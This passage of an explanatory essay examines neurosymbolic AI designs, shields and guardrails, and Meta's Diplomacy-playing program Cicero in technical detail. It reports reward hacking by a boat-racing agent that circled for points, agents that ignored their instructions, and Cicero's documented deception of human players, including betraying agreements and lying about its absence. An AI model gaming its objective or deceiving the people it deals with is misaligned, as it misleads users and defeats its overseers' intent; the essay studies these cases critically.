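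d'Avila Garcez wants to run the process in both directions, extracting rules from a trained network, reasoning with them and putting them back. A network that has learned to compare the heights of towers might yield a general rule about size: whatever is bigger than one thing is also bigger than everything smaller than that thing. The rule then applies to any number of towers, and to numerals as well. He admits that extracting knowledge from something as large as a language model is daunting and may be impossible. And an extracted rule that matches the network closely on familiar cases could still be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

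### A robot, a parcel and a locked door

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from the hall to the office. The door between them is locked, and the key is in the hall. A language model proposes a plan, and a checker tests each step against a stored description of the situation and a list of what each action requires.

| Proposed step | Requirement | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the parcel | Robot and parcel are in the same room | Legal; the robot now holds the parcel |
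| Go to the office | The door is unlocked | Illegal; the door is locked |
| Put down the parcel | Robot holds the parcel | Not checked |

The checker rejects the plan and returns the failed requirement to the model. The model then generates a new plan: pick up the key, unlock the door, pick up the parcel, go to the office and put the parcel down. Every step is now legal, and the final situation matches the stored goal, "parcel in office", so the checker accepts the plan.

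The model doesn't need to be reliable for this to work, as long as it eventually proposes a legal plan. But the checker depends on an accurate description of the hall. If the camera mistakes a locked door for an unlocked one, the checker will approve the first plan and the robot will drive into the door.

### What hybrids should be able to do

Advocates promise several benefits from such designs, each of which can be put as a claim that an experiment could refute:

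1. A hybrid trained on small problems stays accurate on larger ones, where a network alone gets worse.
2. A hybrid reaches the same accuracy with fewer training examples.
3. A hybrid never breaks a stated rule, even on inputs unlike any in its training.
4. When someone edits the stored goal, the system's behaviour changes to match, with no retraining.

Some evidence supports the claim that hybrid systems generalise better. Marra and colleagues cite hybrids that learned to sort or to reason about graphs on small examples and then handled larger ones. Another hybrid did better than ordinary networks when tested on longer sums, or a Tower of Hanoi with more disks, than those used in training. These are tidy problems whose rules hold at every size. Marra and colleagues present wider generalisation as a hypothesis and say it depends on whether the rules are still valid in the new setting.

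Hybrid systems can learn from less data than neural networks alone. Jiayuan Mao combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. But this advantage can disappear as data become plentiful. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that finds the structure of conversations, using logical rules to make up for scarce labels. With more labelled data, a simpler network without the rules performed better.

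Delvecchio and colleagues also compared seven hybrids with purely neural competitors on established benchmarks, leaving out toy tasks that researchers had designed to suit their own methods. The hybrids won two of the seven comparisons. One win, by 10.8 points, was at identifying relations between people and things mentioned in a document. The other was over GPT-3.5, but the hybrid was scored on whether its two top-ranked answers were both correct and GPT-3.5 on ordinary accuracy, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The worst loss, by 20 points, was at checking factual claims. The systems are old and the comparison measured only performance, but the results give little support to the idea that adding rules generally makes a system more accurate.

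Enforcing rules is a stronger reason to use them. Developers can discourage a network from breaking a rule by subtracting points in training, but that only sets a price. If the robot earns 10 points for a quick delivery and loses 4 for using a closed corridor, training will favour the corridor whenever it makes the difference. A "shield" instead removes forbidden actions before the robot can choose them. If π(a) is the probability the network gives to action a, and safe(a) is 1 when the rules allow the action and 0 when they don't, the new probability is:

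π′(a) = π(a) × safe(a) / Σ π(b) × safe(b), summed over all actions b

Suppose the network gives 60% to the closed corridor, 30% to the lift and 10% to waiting. The shield changes these to 0%, 75% and 25%. The closed corridor gets 0% however badly the network was trained, provided that the shield has correct information about which corridors are closed and at least one action is allowed. Shields also have drawbacks. Delvecchio and colleagues report a study in which adjusting the rewards worked better than shielding when the agent had to explore a lot, but worse when the rules matched the task exactly.

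None of the seven comparisons tests whether people can change a hybrid's goal. This omission matters because a language model's instructions are also a goal that anyone can read and edit. In a hybrid, changing "parcel in office" to "parcel in kitchen" changes the test that every plan must pass. Changing a language model's instructions usually changes what it does, but OpenAI's agents spent days working on something else despite their instructions.

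### What the history of AI suggests

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge. Many computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says the built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, but progress then levelled off and a method that could use more computing power overtook it.

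Sutton recommends building in only general methods of discovery, above all search and learning. This leaves room for some hybrids, because a planner is a form of search. He would accept a robot that searches through possible plans, but he would object to a person writing down how doors work. In 2025 he told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

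Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples were closed tasks, such as board games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. That reply is much less convincing now, because open-ended conversation has become the best-known success of large-scale learning. The hybrid that lost its advantage when it got more labelled data also fits Sutton's pattern.

But the history Sutton describes is about knowledge, and many rules aren't knowledge. A speed limit is something people chose and want drivers to obey, so no amount of driving data could show that it is false. The same goes for a rule that a robot must stay out of a hospital ward. More computing power may give the robot a better model of the ward than any programmer could write, but it doesn't make the rule unnecessary.

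### A fixed objective with a learned world model

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design along these lines in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He shares Marcus's view that a system needs a model of the world and Sutton's view that it should learn the model. In LeCun's design, a network learns to predict how a situation will change after an action, and a separate module calculates the cost of each predicted situation. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that make the total cost as small as possible:

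minimise Σ C(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, f is the learned model of the world and C is the cost. The designers fix part of the cost, and another part is trained to predict future costs. The system is therefore built around an explicit objective and plans towards it every time it acts. But it may contain no symbols. It could represent a room as a long list of numbers that nobody can read, which makes it hard to write a cost that refers to, say, a closed corridor.

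LeCun has also said that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual worry is that training has to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and a logical rule has no small changes, only true and false. Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that this rules out symbolic parts. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, and the only information in training is that they add up to 3. If p(i) and q(j) are the probabilities it gives to each reading of the two digits, the probability of a correct sum is:

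p(0)q(3) + p(1)q(2) + p(2)q(1) + p(3)q(0)

A symbolic program finds the four combinations. Training then adjusts the network to raise their total probability, which changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. Harder rules can allow an enormous number of combinations, so the more serious problem is the amount of computation required.

### Prediction without goals

Sutton regards the lack of a goal as a defect in language models, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that goals are what would make a very capable system dangerous. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. Its world model would generate theories to account for the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence on the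 web as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate.

The Scientist AI has been proposed as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. This is like the robot's checker, except that it learns how the world works instead of relying on a hand-written list. It could catch dangers that no programmer foresaw, but it lacks the certainty of a fixed rule.

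The proposal doesn't entirely avoid goals. Someone could turn a good predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely make them rich and then carrying out the answer. People who use the predictor as a guardrail also still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

### The boat that went in circles

Writing a goal down makes it readable, but it may still be the wrong goal. Marra and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network is given three handwritten digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by classifying every digit as 0.

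In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described how they trained a program by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players generally try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

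The goal in this case was completely explicit. It was a number on the screen, and anyone could have read the rules for calculating it. This made it obvious afterwards why the boat was going in circles and which rule needed to change. But it didn't help anyone foresee the problem, because the score looked like a sensible measure of racing until a system searched hard for ways to raise it. A better planner makes this worse, since it examines more plans and is more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reason.

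A stored goal also affects only the parts of a program that use it. Suppose the office robot has a second language model that writes messages to the staff. The checker may guarantee that every plan ends with the parcel in the office, while the second model writes that the parcel will go to the kitchen. To prevent this, the designers have to make the messages depend on the plan.

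## How Cicero joins a language model to a planner

Cicero's planner chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and a language model then writes a message that fits those moves. Bakhtin and colleagues call the planned moves the message's intent. In an online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each player starts with three or four units, which are armies or fleets. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who gets 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across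 water. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich, the attack fails because the two are equally strong. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, the French army takes Munich. Players therefore need allies, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

Most games end without an outright winner. When that happened in Cicero's games, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If five surviving players have 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4 centres, the player with 10 gets 100/254, or about 39%, and the player with 5 gets about 10%.

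### Why self-play isn't enough

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. This works very well in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For any finite game of this kind, self-play with enough computing power can find a policy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

That guarantee no longer holds when players need allies. Suppose France and Germany want to attack a region together. Either one can attack while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well, but a support order has no effect unless it matches the ally's move. Copies of a program may settle on one arrangement while people expect the other. Language is the extreme case, because a private code would serve the copies as well as English, and nothing would lead them to English.

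In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games, on a version of Diplomacy that has no messages. In a two-player variant, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older program trained on human games. DORA scored 11%, while an equally good player would average 14.3%. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly when playing with each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run had probably produced its own conventions, which worked only among players who shared them.

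DORA had similar trouble playing against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament without messages in which DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Diplodocus, which also learned by self-play but with a penalty for straying from human habits, came first.

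By contrast, a network that only imitates people can play worse than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a network trained to copy chess players rated 1900 to 1999 plays worse than those players at all but the fastest time limits. Lowering the temperature, which lets a network outplay weak players by averaging out their mistakes, doesn't close the gap. Strong players probably get much of their strength from looking ahead, which a network that only copies their moves doesn't do.

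### One turn through the system

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues' paper, Cicero is playing Austria and has asked Italy to support its army's move from Vienna to Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. The program then goes through these steps:

1. A network trained on human games takes in the board, the recent moves and the conversation, and estimates how likely each player is to choose each set of orders.
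2. The planner adjusts these estimates according to how much each set of orders would benefit the player, then picks the orders for Cicero that do best against the predicted orders of the others.
3. The program combines Cicero's orders with a suitable set of orders for Italy to form the intent.
4. The dialogue model drafts a message from the intent, the board and the conversation. Here it writes, "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL", meaning that the unit in Serbia will support the one in Greece into Bulgaria.
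5. Filters check the draft. If they reject it, the dialogue model writes another.
6. The program plans again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

In step 3, the program considers only orders that Italy is reasonably likely to give and that a person might plausibly discuss at that point in the conversation. It then chooses the ones that give Cicero the highest expected score. Since the planner has taken Italy's interests into account, the proposals tend to suit both sides.

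The conversation can also change the plan. In another example, Cicero plays France and has offered to end a fight with England. If England agrees, the planner predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and Cicero pulls back its own fleet and begins moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, and Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, since moving them would leave it too exposed.

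### Labelling human messages with intents

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. After pretraining on web text, it trained on 40,408 online games of Diplomacy containing nearly 13 million messages. It learned to predict each message from the conversation so far, the board, recent moves and the sender's skill rating. During play, the program always sets this rating to that of the top fifth of players, so that the model imitates the better ones.

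So far this is ordinary imitation. To connect the model to the planner, the designers also gave it the intent behind each message, but the human games didn't record what players intended. The moves players later made are a poor substitute. If a player promised support and then attacked, the attack would contradict the message it labeled, and a model trained on many such labels would learn to ignore them. Players also change their minds later in the conversation, so their moves may not match what they intended when they wrote a message.

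*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes the solution, another network that the designers trained to predict players' moves from their conversations. They left out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, using a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut off the conversation just after it and added invented lines in which both players said they had entered their orders. The network then predicted the moves that would follow if the talk had ended there in agreement. On 194 messages labelled by hand, its predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version.

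The dialogue model writes different messages for different intents. In one position, with Cicero playing England, the designers gave the model an intent to land an army in Belgium, and it asked France for support. When they changed the intent to helping France into Belgium, the model offered France support instead, without any retraining. This modestly supports the idea that people should be able to redirect a hybrid system by editing a stored goal.

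### Expected value and human habits

The planner uses an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues developed for games including Diplomacy without messages. It predicts that each player will try to score well without straying too far from what people usually do. For player i, the quantity to maximise is:

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is player i's policy, which gives a probability to each possible set of orders, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. The expected score is uᵢ, and τᵢ is the policy of a network trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

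D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over all sets of orders a

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to orders that people rarely choose. λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so the planner works in rounds. In round t, it calculates Q(a), the expected score of each set of orders against the other players' current predicted policies. It then computes a new policy and averages it with the earlier ones:

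π_new(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

πₜ = ((t − 1)/t) πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) π_new

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The averaging gives the tenth round a weight of one tenth, which keeps the predictions from swinging back and forth as the players respond to one another.

Suppose a player has three options, and λ is 0.1. The first option's weight is 0.7 × e², or about 5.17. The second's is 0.2 × e³, or 4.02, and the third's is 0.1 × e^2.5, or 1.22. Dividing each weight by the total of 10.41 gives the fourth row of this table. The other rows use other values of λ.

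| | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| New policy, λ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| New policy, λ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| New policy, λ = 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

The prediction stays close to human habit when λ is high and puts nearly all the probability on the best option when λ is low. Lowering the temperature would instead have favoured the most popular option. The piKL update can promote a better move that only a minority of people would play, so it can correct a mistake that most people make.

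Jacob and colleagues proved that, after many rounds, a piKL policy's divergence from the human policy is at most about the largest possible score divided by λ. This guarantee is weak in practice. With a maximum score of 1 and λ at 0.1, the limit is 10, so a player could always choose a move that people make once in 22,000 times.

Their experiments are more convincing. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human moves better than a planner with no penalty for unusual moves did, and was slightly better at winning. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore did not weaken its play in this setting, presumably because it made cooperation easier.

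Because Cicero can't determine in advance whether an opponent plays by habit or calculates carefully, it draws λ at random in each round from six values when predicting other players. These values range from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments for the position. Cicero uses 0.003 for its own final choice. At that setting, it will choose a move that people are ten times less likely to make if the move raises its expected score by 0.007, on a scale where the average player gets 0.143.

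### Private deals and false thanks

A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the planner considers only 35 for each player, some from the imitation network and some from a network trained by self-play. It looks only one turn ahead. For each combination of orders it tries, it applies the game's rules to find the next position and uses a value function to estimate the final scores from there.

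Private conversations complicate the predictions. France can't react to a deal that Cicero, playing Italy, makes privately with Austria. The planner therefore predicts each opponent's orders separately, using only that player's conversation with Cicero. But opponents also make deals that Cicero can't see. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero doesn't know which they chose, but their orders will probably match. To allow for this, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of the opponents' predicted orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as they would in human games.

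Messages can also mislead a network that only imitates. In one position, the imitation network gave a 94% chance that England, the power it was playing, would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. After that message, the network gave an 85% chance that England would send the army to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, people usually send thanks like this after a real agreement, so the message is good evidence of one, but sending it doesn't create an agreement.

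The designers say the planner removes this weakness. A message can change what the imitation network predicts, but the planner still calculates whether the move would help the player who makes it. Cicero handles a suspicious promise the same way during play, without a separate lie detector. It considers both what people usually do after such a message and whether the sender would gain from breaking the promise.

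### Learning what a position is worth

All these calculations depend on the value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from the position on the board. Training it on human results alone would have limited it to about 100,000 final outcomes. One game's result is also weak evidence of how good a position was halfway through, because so much can happen afterwards.

They used self-play instead, with a version of piKL that kept the simulated players close to human habits. On each turn, the program computes a policy for all seven players and uses the rules to find the positions that could follow. The training target for the current position s is the average value of those next positions:

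target = Σ p(a) V(f(s, a)), summed over combinations of orders a

V is the current value function, p(a) is the probability of a combination of orders, and f(s, a) is the position those orders lead to. Suppose the three possible next positions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values for France of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. The target for France is then 0.21. If the network's estimate was 0.15, training raises it. Positions at the end of the game have known scores, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions.

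The simulated players never talk, because generating their conversations would have taken far too much computing power. Instead, the designers used an imitation network that predicts all seven players' moves together. If the French and German players in the human games coordinated their moves by talking, the network can reproduce that coordination without seeing their messages. Replacing Cicero's value function with one learned only from human games lowered its average score from 32.0% to 25.8% in simulated games against six imitation agents.

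So reinforcement learning improved Cicero's judgement of the board, but it didn't train the dialogue model, which learned to write by imitation.

### Filtering bad drafts

Even with an intent to follow, the dialogue model makes mistakes. It miscounts armies, describes moves that never happened and contradicts its earlier messages. The designers trained 16 classifiers to catch such errors. They made examples of bad messages by altering human ones, for instance by changing "Paris" to "Picardy" or having a weaker model fill in missing words. They also deleted parts of conversations so that a sensible reply became a non sequitur. The program rejects a draft if any classifier's estimated probability that it is nonsense exceeds that classifier's threshold.

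A second filter checks whether a draft fits the intent. It adds the draft to the conversation and calculates whether this makes Cicero's planned orders less likely. If Cicero plans to move to Belgium, a message that promises to stay out of Belgium should fail this test.

The third main filter looks for messages that are accurate but unwise to send. Cicero bases its messages on the orders it currently plans to give, which makes it easier to cooperate with but risks revealing to an enemy where it will attack. In sensitive situations, the program compares eight drafts by predicting how the recipient would respond to each and how that response would affect Cicero's expected score. It discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random.

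Cicero also uses some simple hand-written rules. One blocks exact repeats within a turn, and another blocks about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tends to generate made-up details about a personal life.

### How well the components worked

Two expert players rated the dialogue model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They compared the model with one version without intents and another without intents or information about the board.

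| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model a description of the board did most to prevent mistakes about the board, while adding intents did more to keep messages in line with the plan. Messages that didn't fit the plan fell from 30 to 9 out of 126. The experts who judged the messages had co-written the paper and had chosen situations they found interesting, but they didn't know which version of the model had written each message.

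The nonsense filter caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test set of 362 messages. On the larger set that the designers used to adjust it, the filter rejected 63% of all messages, although only 24% were nonsense. The figures in the supplementary materials imply that it rejected about 55% of the sensible messages as well. This loss is acceptable because the model can write another draft within seconds, whereas Cicero can lose an ally by sending a nonsensical message.

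In a test, the filter for intents caught 13 of the 20 messages that contradicted their intent, a recall of 65%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different. The filter also rejected about 24% of the other messages, or roughly 240. The filter for unwise messages did only modestly better than chance. When experts preferred one of two drafts, they chose the one this filter had accepted in 62% of cases.

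The designers also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed a component and had Cicero play simulated games against six agents that imitated people.

| Version of Cicero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% |
| About four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% |
| Value function learned from human games | 25.8% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
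| Sends no messages and ignores them when planning | 10.8% |

These results give no sign that intents or filters help Cicero win. The small gains from removing them could be chance, but the designers also suggest that Cicero sends more messages without filters, and that the imitation agents become friendlier to anyone who writes to them a lot, almost regardless of the content. Removing intents and filters also made no clear difference against six copies of the full Cicero (14.5%, where an equal player gets 14.3%). People are probably less forgiving of nonsense than imitation agents, but these games can't confirm that. The evidence for intents is therefore mostly that they improve the messages.

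The evidence for planning is much stronger. A single imitation agent among six Ciceros averaged only 4.5%.

### Whether "symbolic planning" is a fair name

The supplementary materials describe intents as an interface between "symbolic reasoning and neural dialogue generation". Most of Cicero's tasks combine learned and hand-written parts:

| Task | Learned | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves | Imitation and self-play networks | The piKL algorithm |
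| Evaluating moves | Value function | Rules of the game and scoring |
| Choosing an intent | Network that predicts what people would discuss | Procedure for picking among the options |
| Writing messages | Dialogue model | Sample opening messages from experts |
| Rejecting drafts | Classifiers and move predictions | Thresholds, blocked phrases and rules about repeats |
| Deciding when to write | Scheduling network | Extra rules, such as trying to write to everyone each turn for the first two years |

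The planner works with symbols. The order "A MUN - BUR" always means that the army in Munich moves to Burgundy, and a program can apply the rules to determine what happens. An intent is a list of such orders, so anyone who knows the notation can check what Cicero is planning.

Cicero's planner searches over symbolic moves, guided by trained neural networks, which puts Cicero in the same family as AlphaGo. The networks suggest the options, predict what people will do and estimate how good each position is, and a hand-written algorithm combines their numbers. Calling this "symbolic reasoning" overstates what the planner does, because it has no written knowledge about trust or alliances and doesn't deduce its moves from stated principles.

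In Communications of the ACM in 2022, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis emphasised the hand-written side of Cicero, describing it as an elaborately engineered, partly neurosymbolic system and a reminder that there is more to language processing than deep learning. They are right about the engineering, since the designers had to decide what an intent was, how to detect lies in the training data and which networks would feed which others. But the system also relied on extensive learning, and without its networks it would have had very little to plan with.

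Marcus and Davis also doubted that the design would carry over to other tasks. They guessed that even a new map, or a rule allowing forces to travel by air, would mean retraining Cicero almost from scratch. This seems likely, because the value function would have been trained on a game without aircraft, and there would be no human games with aircraft to learn from. A programmer could add aircraft to the hand-written rules in an afternoon, but explicit rules are easy to change only if the learned parts don't depend on the old ones. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) have since shown in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that ready-made language models can play the full game without special training.

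### Limits that the designers admit

Cicero still sent some messages that misdescribed the board, contradicted its plans or were strategically poor. In one test game, Cicero suggested that Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, move an army to Venice, then later objected to the move. The designers suspect that league players overlooked such mistakes partly because people make similar ones and partly because they had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, so longer negotiations would be a harder test.

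Intents also express only part of what a negotiator needs. An intent lists moves for two players, which is enough to propose a joint attack. The planner can't use one to make the dialogue model find out what Russia is planning, reveal a secret at the right moment or explain why Cicero broke a promise. The model may still write such messages, because people do, but the planner doesn't control that content. The designers considered richer intents, including ones that covered other players' moves or set a particular tone, but these were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

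The most serious limit is that Cicero reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. Its intents include moves for the next turn, but an imitation network supplies them. The value function estimates the game's eventual outcome, but only from the board and recent moves, not from what the players have said to each other. If Cicero makes a promise in spring and breaks it in autumn, the planner can't calculate how much the lost trust will hurt Cicero in later years. That is a large gap in a game about alliances, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concluded that Cicero wins most of its games without having mastered persuasion.

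## What Cicero's games show about the objection

A Diplomacy player can win by moving well or by talking well. A program that won by persuading people would be a strong answer to the mimicry objection. The answer would be weaker if the program found good moves and chatted plausibly, since computers were finding good moves in board games long before they could hold a conversation.

### The 2022 league

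Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. It is fairer to compare Cicero's score with the 14.3% that a player of equal strength would get. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

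The opponents didn't know they were playing a program. One mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody's messages during the games showed any suspicion.

This is good evidence that the whole program plays well under the league's conditions, which probably suited it. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a blog post about the result, suggests that surprising breakthroughs usually involve a problem that was easier than it looked. The five-minute negotiation turns made this problem easier, because they leave people little time for elaborate schemes. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, according to Meta AI, and The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* reports that the people it tended to beat sent half as many. A program can easily keep up six conversations at once, so part of Cicero's advantage may have come from how much it wrote.

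The league results also don't show how much Cicero's messages contributed beyond its moves. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that Cicero's planner works much like earlier programs that had already reached human level in Diplomacy played without messages. Perhaps a program with the same moves and duller messages would have done just as well. Testing this would require changing the messages while keeping the planner the same.

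### Changing what Cicero can say

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three sent ordinary messages in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old human games, matched only for the year and for the countries of the sender and recipient.

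The best of these conditions, limited to messages about moves, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France rather than Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), so the choice of country mattered about 14 times as much as the content of the messages.

The researchers assigned the countries and the messaging conditions at random, so they can tell that the assignment caused these differences, which the league's results can't show. But these are effects on other copies of Cicero. Messages may have little to add there, because each copy plans in the same way and can already predict the others fairly well, and it won't accept a proposal that its planner rates as bad for it. Messages mattered much more in Bakhtin and colleagues' simulated games against agents that imitate people. Those agents respond to friendly messages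 out of habit, as people often do.

### Games against people who expected a bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. This time the players knew they would face a program. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the orders they were planning, and they labelled the messages they sent and received as truthful or lies.

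Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The results by country are more convincing. Playing as Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while people averaged 1.0. Playing as Italy, which needs careful coordination between armies and fleets, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9. Cicero was ahead with all seven countries, though some of these averages come from only a few games.

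To measure persuasion, the researchers used a program that translates messages into moves. They counted an attempt as successful if one player suggested a move that the other hadn't planned, and the other then made it. They used the same program to look for broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
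|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another. Together with its lead in supply centres, this suggests Cicero won mainly through its moves. The low persuasion rate is weaker evidence that Cicero negotiates badly. People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, so they may have turned down good proposals because they suspected a bot had sent them. The measure also puts Cicero at a disadvantage because Cicero looks for moves the other player is already likely to accept, and a suggestion that matches the recipient's existing plan can't count as a success.

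The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know a program might be playing. Their evidence is an F-score that averaged 0.81 by the end of a game. The score combines the share of the bots that a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Ciceros, so if the score measures how well people picked out the bots, a player who accused every opponent would also get about 0.8.

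### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and disagreed. In *AI Deception*, they accused Cicero of premeditated deception, betrayal and outright lies.

Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, Cicero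 said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. This definition is about behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether Cicero has beliefs or wants anything. By that standard the North Sea exchange looks deceptive. It is harder to determine whether the deception was premeditated. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany. But Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it may have changed its plan more than once. An intent also can't express a promise to help *if* someone invades, because it lists moves without conditions. The dialogue model may have supplied the promise because people make such promises. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether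 Cicero was already planning to attack when it wrote to England, but a record of its intents at the time would be.

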